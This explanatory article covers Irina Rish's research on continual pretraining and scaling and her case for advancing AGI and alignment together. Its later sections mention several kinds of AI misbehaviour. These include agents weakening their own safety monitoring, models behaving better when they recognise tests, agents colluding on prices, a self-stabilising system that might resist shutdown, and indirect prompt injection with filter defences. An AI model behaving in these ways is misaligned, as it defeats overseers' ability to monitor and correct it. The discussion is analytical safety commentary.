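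For developers who plan updates from the start, the researchers propose a schedule that avoids raising the learning rate a second time. The rate falls to a moderate level early in training and stays there as long as new data keeps coming. Whenever the developer needs a finished model, a short final decay produces one, and later training resumes from the version saved before that decay. In small models, this schedule worked about as well as the usual one, but the researchers tried it only on successive parts of the same dataset. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did something similar at much larger scale when it continued training its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion tokens. It started from a version whose learning rate had not yet decayed and used 30 percent replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its language ability.

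### More languages and a cheaper way to remember

In 2025 Rish's group studied replay again, this time with longer sequences of data. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. They also continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on Arabic and Japanese.

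They combined replay with gradient alignment. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of data would move the parameters. If the gradients of two batches point in similar directions, learning from one helps with the other, and if they point in opposite directions, learning from one causes forgetting of the other. The researchers encouraged agreement with a simple method called Reptile. After every 500 batches, it keeps only a tenth of the change that those batches made:

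new parameters = old parameters + 0.1 × (current parameters − old parameters)

Earlier theoretical work showed that repeating this step approximately favours solutions where the gradients of different batches agree. The step adds almost no computation.

Combining replay with Reptile reduced forgetting more than either alone at every model size. In the five-language test, the combination with 50 percent replay left the model slightly better on earlier languages, on average, than at its previous best. Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, Abbes and colleagues added old data on top of the new, so 25 percent replay increased the computation per new token by a third and 50 percent replay doubled it. They found that replaying 25 percent was a better use of computing power than using a larger model, but that increasing replay from 25 to 50 percent was a worse use of it than a larger model.

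Surprisingly, the 6-billion-parameter model averaged 77.1 percent on three English benchmarks with Reptile and 50 percent replay, while a model trained on all three languages at once averaged 72.6. Abbes and colleagues suggest that learning the languages in order may have helped, as a well-planned curriculum helps a student. The extra training on replayed data may also explain the difference. Three benchmarks are too few to show that sequential training is better in general, and none of them tests French or German. The researchers call for longer sequences and direct measurements of what the models retain.

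Other researchers are still working on how much to replay. *Replay on Demand* (September 2026), which is about balancing adaptation and forgetting, cites both studies described here.

Abbes and colleagues used Frontier, Summit's faster successor at Oak Ridge. They credit a 2024 award from ALCC, another Department of Energy computing program. The award's title is almost the same as the INCITE project's, but the 2024–25 list in the DOE Office of Science's *Current Awards* contains neither that title nor Rish's name. The list includes 710,000 Frontier node-hours for Jens Glaser of Oak Ridge to develop continually learning models for scientific images. The group thanks Glaser for help with Summit. This could be the award they credit, but neither source connects the two.

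### Forecasting, images and compressed models

The lab also applied the foundation-model approach to data other than text. Lag-Llama, which it released with several partners, forecasts time series such as electricity use or traffic. The CERC-AAI Lab describes it as the first open-source foundation model for this task. The model predicts the next value from earlier values at chosen intervals, or lags, such as an hour, a day or a week before. It gives a range of likely outcomes instead of a single number. After a little extra training on each new dataset, Lag-Llama had the best average ranking among the methods its developers compared. Amazon's Chronos models soon forecast more accurately than Lag-Llama in Amazon's own 2024 tests, without extra training on the new data.

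Robin is a suite of vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. The team built them by connecting existing language models, such as Pythia and Mistral, to existing image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers that a language model can process. They varied the size of both parts to study how each affects the result. Their main finding, made using Robin and reported in a 2025 paper, was that the usual ways of evaluating such models have weaknesses. In the same paper they introduced CHIRP, a benchmark that requires longer answers. Newer open families such as Alibaba's Qwen-VL have since replaced the Robin models as working tools. The lab also used vision-language models to study ethics.

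Rish's work with the company Nolano.ai aims to make models smaller and cheaper to run. In *AI & Scale*, a 2025 talk, Rish connects this interest in efficiency to a wider move away from just making models bigger. The main result is Spectra, a 2024 suite that includes "ternary" models, in which almost every parameter is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scaling factor. Such a parameter needs about 1.6 bits of memory instead of the usual 16. The ternary model with 3.9 billion parameters takes up less memory than an ordinary model with 830 million. It matched an ordinary model of its own size on tests of common sense and knowledge, but was less accurate at predicting web text. Spectra's models were each trained on 300 billion tokens. In 2025 Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a ternary model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens.

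## Rish's case for pursuing AGI and alignment together

Rish wants AI to become more general and autonomous, and wants research on its safety to advance at the same time. Some safety advocates would rather slow AI's progress until safety research has caught up. Rish has explained, mostly in talks and interviews, why she disagrees.

### Caution without fear

In 2022 Rish discussed AGI, scaling laws and existential risk with Michaël Trazzi on his podcast The Inside View. Another interview, in December of that year, focused more on how people and machines should work together. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *AGI, Complex Systems, Transhumanism*, she suggested viewing AI as a tool that extends human abilities instead of something to control and regulate. She also advised against aiming to surpass human intelligence, and thought that combining human and AI abilities would do far more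 good. This is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI definition of AGI on her slides, since a system that met it would hardly need a human partner.

Rish stated her position more directly on 9 December 2023 at the Alignment Workshop, a meeting of AI safety researchers. She recalled that when her program began four years earlier, everyone was excited about building AGI as soon as possible and people talked much less about safety. She still wanted broad systems that don't need constant supervision, but the question now was how to make them "reasonably safe" too. She described herself as "more like a techno-optimist", said that researchers should work on alignment and capabilities together, and concluded in favor of "caution without fear".

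The phrase comes from Marc Stiegler's science fiction story *The Gentle Seduction*, which Rish retold in her 2024 keynote to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*. The main character's mind travels the galaxy and learns what happened to civilisations whose technology advanced beyond their control. Some rushed ahead carelessly and ended badly. Others slowly died out because frightened governments stifled progress. Only those that proceeded cautiously but without fear survived.

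Rish applied the story to a current dispute. After open letters in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, she became involved in AI Optimism, a movement founded by the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. She said its members want people to be able to use and contribute to AI without overly strict regulation. They think stopping progress could be as dangerous as the outcomes that others fear.

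The two dangers in the story may be less alike than they look, because a society can end a pause but cannot recover from extinction. Rish's comparison works better against restrictions that become permanent, or against a delay that causes many deaths by holding back medicine. A developer who accepts "caution without fear" also still has to decide which test results should stop a training run.

### Trade-off or synergy?

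Rish has also brought AGI and alignment together in a workshop series on neural scaling laws, which began in October 2021. *The 4th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), held in New Orleans, was subtitled "Towards Maximally Beneficial AGI", and its organisers planned to explore the trade-off between AI's capabilities and its alignment with human values. Rish also used the word "trade-off" in the descriptions of her 2023 and 2024 courses on scaling and alignment. *The 7th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), from the CERC-AAI Lab, listed the relationship among its topics as an open question: "Capabilities vs alignment trade-off or capabilities+alignment synergy?"

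The workshops have also included critics. One panel brought together Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who have all warned of catastrophic risks from AI, with Belrose and Yann LeCun, who are more sceptical of those risks. Other speakers have included Jared Kaplan, on scaling laws, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, on grokking.

In the 2024 keynote, Rish asked whether larger models need fewer examples and reminders to learn how to behave properly, and called this the "sample complexity of alignment". The answer could help decide whether capability and alignment trade off or reinforce each other. A researcher could train models of several sizes on human feedback and plot the number of examples each one needs to reach a fixed standard. If the number falls as models grow, capability helps with at least one part of alignment. However, a model can quickly learn which answers people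 approve of and still act differently when nobody is checking.

The most recent numbered workshop gave alignment less attention. The CERC in Autonomous AI Lab's *The 8th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2025), held in San Diego and subtitled "Now with Inference!", was mainly about running large models quickly and cheaply. Rish's course, however, now gives alignment more attention. Mila's *Courses and Schedule* lists its latest version as "Towards AGI: From Continual Learning to RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to propose and evaluate changes to themselves. According to the course description, this must go together with "recursive self-alignment", which means detecting any loss of safety and preserving alignment from each version to the next.

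The lab's work on forgetting suggests that if training on German text can damage a model's English, training on new material could also damage its safety behaviour. Developers could replay examples of safe behaviour alongside other old data, but they would also need to test for what the model had lost. If the model helps choose both the changes and the tests, an error in its judgement could pass from one version to the next.

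### Forecasts as a safety tool

In the ethics statement of their 2022 BNSL paper, Caballero and colleagues worried that their forecasting formula might speed up progress on capabilities more than progress on safety. They countered that safety researchers could also use it to predict how well their own methods will work on larger models.

That reply does not fully answer the worry, which is about the difference between the two speeds. If capabilities advance twice as fast as alignment and the formula doubles both speeds, the gap between them grows twice as fast as before. The statement also argues, more relevantly, that earlier scaling laws predicted training loss fairly well but were less reliable for performance on particular tasks, including tests relevant to safety. Some of these measures, such as how easily people can control a model, might improve with scale and then get worse. A formula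 that can express such reversals could therefore help safety more than capabilities, and give warning of deception or dishonesty.

The paper offers limited evidence for this. One of its alignment examples extrapolates the scores of a language model that Anthropic trained with human feedback to be helpful. Helpfulness is part of alignment, but it is also what customers pay for, and a more helpful model is not necessarily more honest. Successful forecasts of deception would be much stronger evidence.

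The statement also raises a problem of fairness. Forecasting requires measurements at several scales, and each one takes computing power, so large companies may be able to forecast further ahead than universities. Public supercomputers narrow this gap a little. Companies could narrow it more by publishing test results for their smaller models, which would let outsiders make forecasts without paying for the training.

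At one of Rish's workshops, Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford asked whether emergent abilities are a mirage, since a sudden jump can result from how researchers score a task. For example, a model might have the same independent chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right. As that chance rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent. Counting only perfect answers therefore shows almost no progress and then a jump, even though accuracy on single digits improves steadily.

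Scoring the parts of a task separately can therefore turn a sharp break, which BNSL cannot predict, into a curve that it can extrapolate. This would help forecast dangerous abilities that involve many steps, such as carrying out a cyberattack. But the attack still succeeds or fails as a whole, so the forecaster also needs to know how success rates on the steps combine into a success rate for the whole attack.

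Safety tests have a further weakness, because a model that recognises one may behave better than usual. For example, a series of models might misbehave in 1 percent of cases when they recognise a test and in 10 percent otherwise. If the smallest model never recognises a test and the largest does so 90 percent of the time, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 10 percent to 1.9 percent. A scaling law could fit that decline perfectly and predict even safer models, although behaviour outside the tests had not improved.

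### The fastest path

In slides presented at a 2023 conference, Caballero and colleagues go further than the paper and argue for finding the quickest route to AGI. They assume that only the fastest path matters, because economic and military competition will lead to its use in the real world, so anyone who wants to steer AGI should identify that path as early as possible. They define the fastest path to "maximally beneficial" AGI as the one that scales best on all the evaluations that matter, for capabilities and alignment at roughly the same time.

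But competition may not select the path that scales best on both capability and alignment. If one training method produced capable models sooner and another produced slightly weaker models that were much easier to control, the slides' premise implies that companies and armies would choose the first. The argument works only if competition also rewards alignment. To some extent it does, because customers don't want an agent that ignores their instructions. But they have less reason to pay for protection against harms that fall on other people, which is why governments regulate pollution and air safety.

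Identifying the fastest path to AGI could also speed up its arrival, because published forecasts would let every competitor abandon weaker methods sooner. A safety group might gain more by keeping some results private or sharing them first with those who can prepare. The slides also differ from Rish's favourite story, in which civilisations choose how quickly to proceed and that choice decides whether they survive. If competition decides the outcome instead, advice to be cautious has little use.

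The slides suggest that computing power probably limits progress on capabilities, while data and measurement limit progress on alignment. If so, more supercomputer time alone will not help the two advance together. Researchers also need better records of what people consider acceptable and better ways to check whether a model complies.

### Teaching a model human values

Rish's group has tried to produce such data for models that take both images and text. The 2024 keynote includes the example of MAGMA, an early vision-language model. When shown a picture of an old woman crossing a road and asked whether to help her, the model answered no, because she was a burden to society. Rish's remedy was to give the model human feedback, as developers already did with language models.

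In *Aligning MAGMA by Few-Shot Learning and Finetuning*, Jean-Charles Layoun, Alexis Roger and Rish tested MAGMA as its developers had released it, with a few examples of good answers in its input, and after further training on such examples. Adding examples to the input requires almost no extra computation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while further training changes them. The comparison is a useful way to find out how much intervention a model needs, but because it covered only one model, it could not test Rish's question of whether larger models need fewer examples.

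Human ratings are slow to collect, so the group also tried to automate them. For *Towards ethical multimodal systems* (2023), the researchers built a database of people's judgements of how ethical a model's answers were. They used it to train two classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, to rate new answers. Automatic ratings make it practical to test models of many sizes, which any scaling law for ethics would require. The classifiers' errors and the human raters' opinions would both carry over into that law's forecasts.

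Rish said in the keynote that whenever she introduces alignment in class, a student asks whose values she means. She compared the search for an answer to invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours patterns that hold across settings. For instance, a classifier trained on cows in green fields may learn to recognise the grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Training on several backgrounds makes it more likely to rely on the animal's shape.

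Rish thinks the philosopher Derek Parfit did something similar when he looked for principles that rival ethical theories could share. An important difference is that researchers can check whether the method has found the right pattern for cows, since everyone agrees which pictures contain them, while ethics has no equivalent list of correct answers. A principle that every tradition accepts may also be too general to settle a hard case. Rish concedes the problem may be unsolvable but thinks researchers can make some progress.

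### Open models and misuse

In the keynote, Rish illustrated the gap between companies and universities with an exchange she had with Kaplan, who had recently helped found Anthropic. She invited him to join an application for time on Frontier, which has about 40,000 graphics processors. He declined because Anthropic already had some. Her strategy is for universities and open-source groups to build good medium-sized models and improve one another's work. She admitted that a richer company could copy whatever succeeds and do it at a larger scale.

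There is a safety argument for open release as well as a political one. The MAGMA experiments were possible because the German company Aleph Alpha had published the model, so Rish's students could test and retrain it without asking permission. Outside researchers can also look inside an open model for the causes of bad behaviour, whereas they can see little more than the answers when a company offers only a chat window.

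The same access helps people with bad intentions. They can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, just as Rish's group trained MAGMA to give better answers. The developer cannot see what they do with their copies or cut off their access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least block an account and fix a weakness once it finds one.

Defenders of openness reply that a release should be judged by the risk it adds to what people can already do. The releases described earlier look safe by that standard. The 7-billion-parameter RedPajama-INCITE model was weaker than Falcon, which anyone could also download, so it gave criminals little new capability. Researchers also benefited a good deal from its well-documented data. Keeping models closed has risks too, because users can trick closed models into misbehaving, and the public then depends on the company's account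 of what happened.

This reply weakens as models become more capable. The first open model with a dangerous ability adds a risk that no later decision can remove. A sensible policy would therefore depend on what a model can do, and would require tests for dangerous abilities before release. If the risk is too high, a developer could still publish the training data, smaller models and test results, which would preserve some of the scrutiny Rish wants.

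### Networks that wait for input

At the Alignment Workshop, Rish also gave a reason to worry less about AI acting on its own. Brains, even those of larval zebrafish, are always active, whereas a transformer computes only when it receives an input. She thought networks without this continuous internal activity were "much less capable of doing things on their own", though she said this was just an opinion.

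Agent software can supply much of the missing activity from outside. It gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model proposes, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This cycle can repeat for hours without human involvement, although the network is idle between runs.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, according to Fortune (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). ABC News reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

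The best reply on Rish's behalf is that her claim was about networks, and these networks ran inside a loop that people had built. The agents in the monitoring cases were also following instructions, however badly they interpreted them. If someone stops the loop, the network stops too, which is an advantage over a system that is active on its own. The distinction matters less in practice because companies deploy the whole system. Stopping the loop also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, which is less likely when an agent weakens its own monitoring.

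The lab's recent safety work also covers the system around the network. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which Rish co-wrote, deals with attackers who hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. The researchers put two filters between the agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes unnecessary information from the agent's requests, so a hijacked agent reveals less private data. The Sanitizer removes suspected instructions from a tool's output before the agent reads it.

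Neither filter requires any change to the model. In tests on four public benchmarks, the filters reduced the success rate of attacks to zero or close to it, while the agents could still do much of their ordinary work. But the researchers also found that the benchmarks contained errors and weak attacks, and that stronger attacks could get past the filters, so they called for harder tests. Their results illustrate the measurement problem, because a perfect score meant only that the filters had stopped the attacks in the benchmarks.

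Filters of this kind would not have prevented the collusion in the lab's pricing experiments, because there was no malicious instruction to remove. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of what market agents learn through reinforcement learning, cites other researchers who have also concluded that reading agents' reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion, but who disagree about how stable such collusion is.

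Rish's claim about internal activity matters more because of her longer-term plans. In the 2024 keynote she suggested that networks with continuous activity, like the brain's, might have much better agency. She also described the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea that intelligence may develop in systems that must keep themselves in a stable condition to survive. On this view, a system that cannot be hurt or die has no need to become intelligent. In her 2025 talk, *AI & Scale*, she again considered moving from transformers to brain-inspired dynamical systems, and *Beyond Scaling* (2026) is subtitled "Toward Continual and Adaptive Intelligence".

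If Rish is right that a lack of internal activity limits today's networks, adding that activity would remove one of her reasons for feeling reassured. A system designed to protect its own stability might also have a reason to resist being switched off. Developing capability and safety together would then mean finding a reliable way to stop such a system before giving it that kind of independence.
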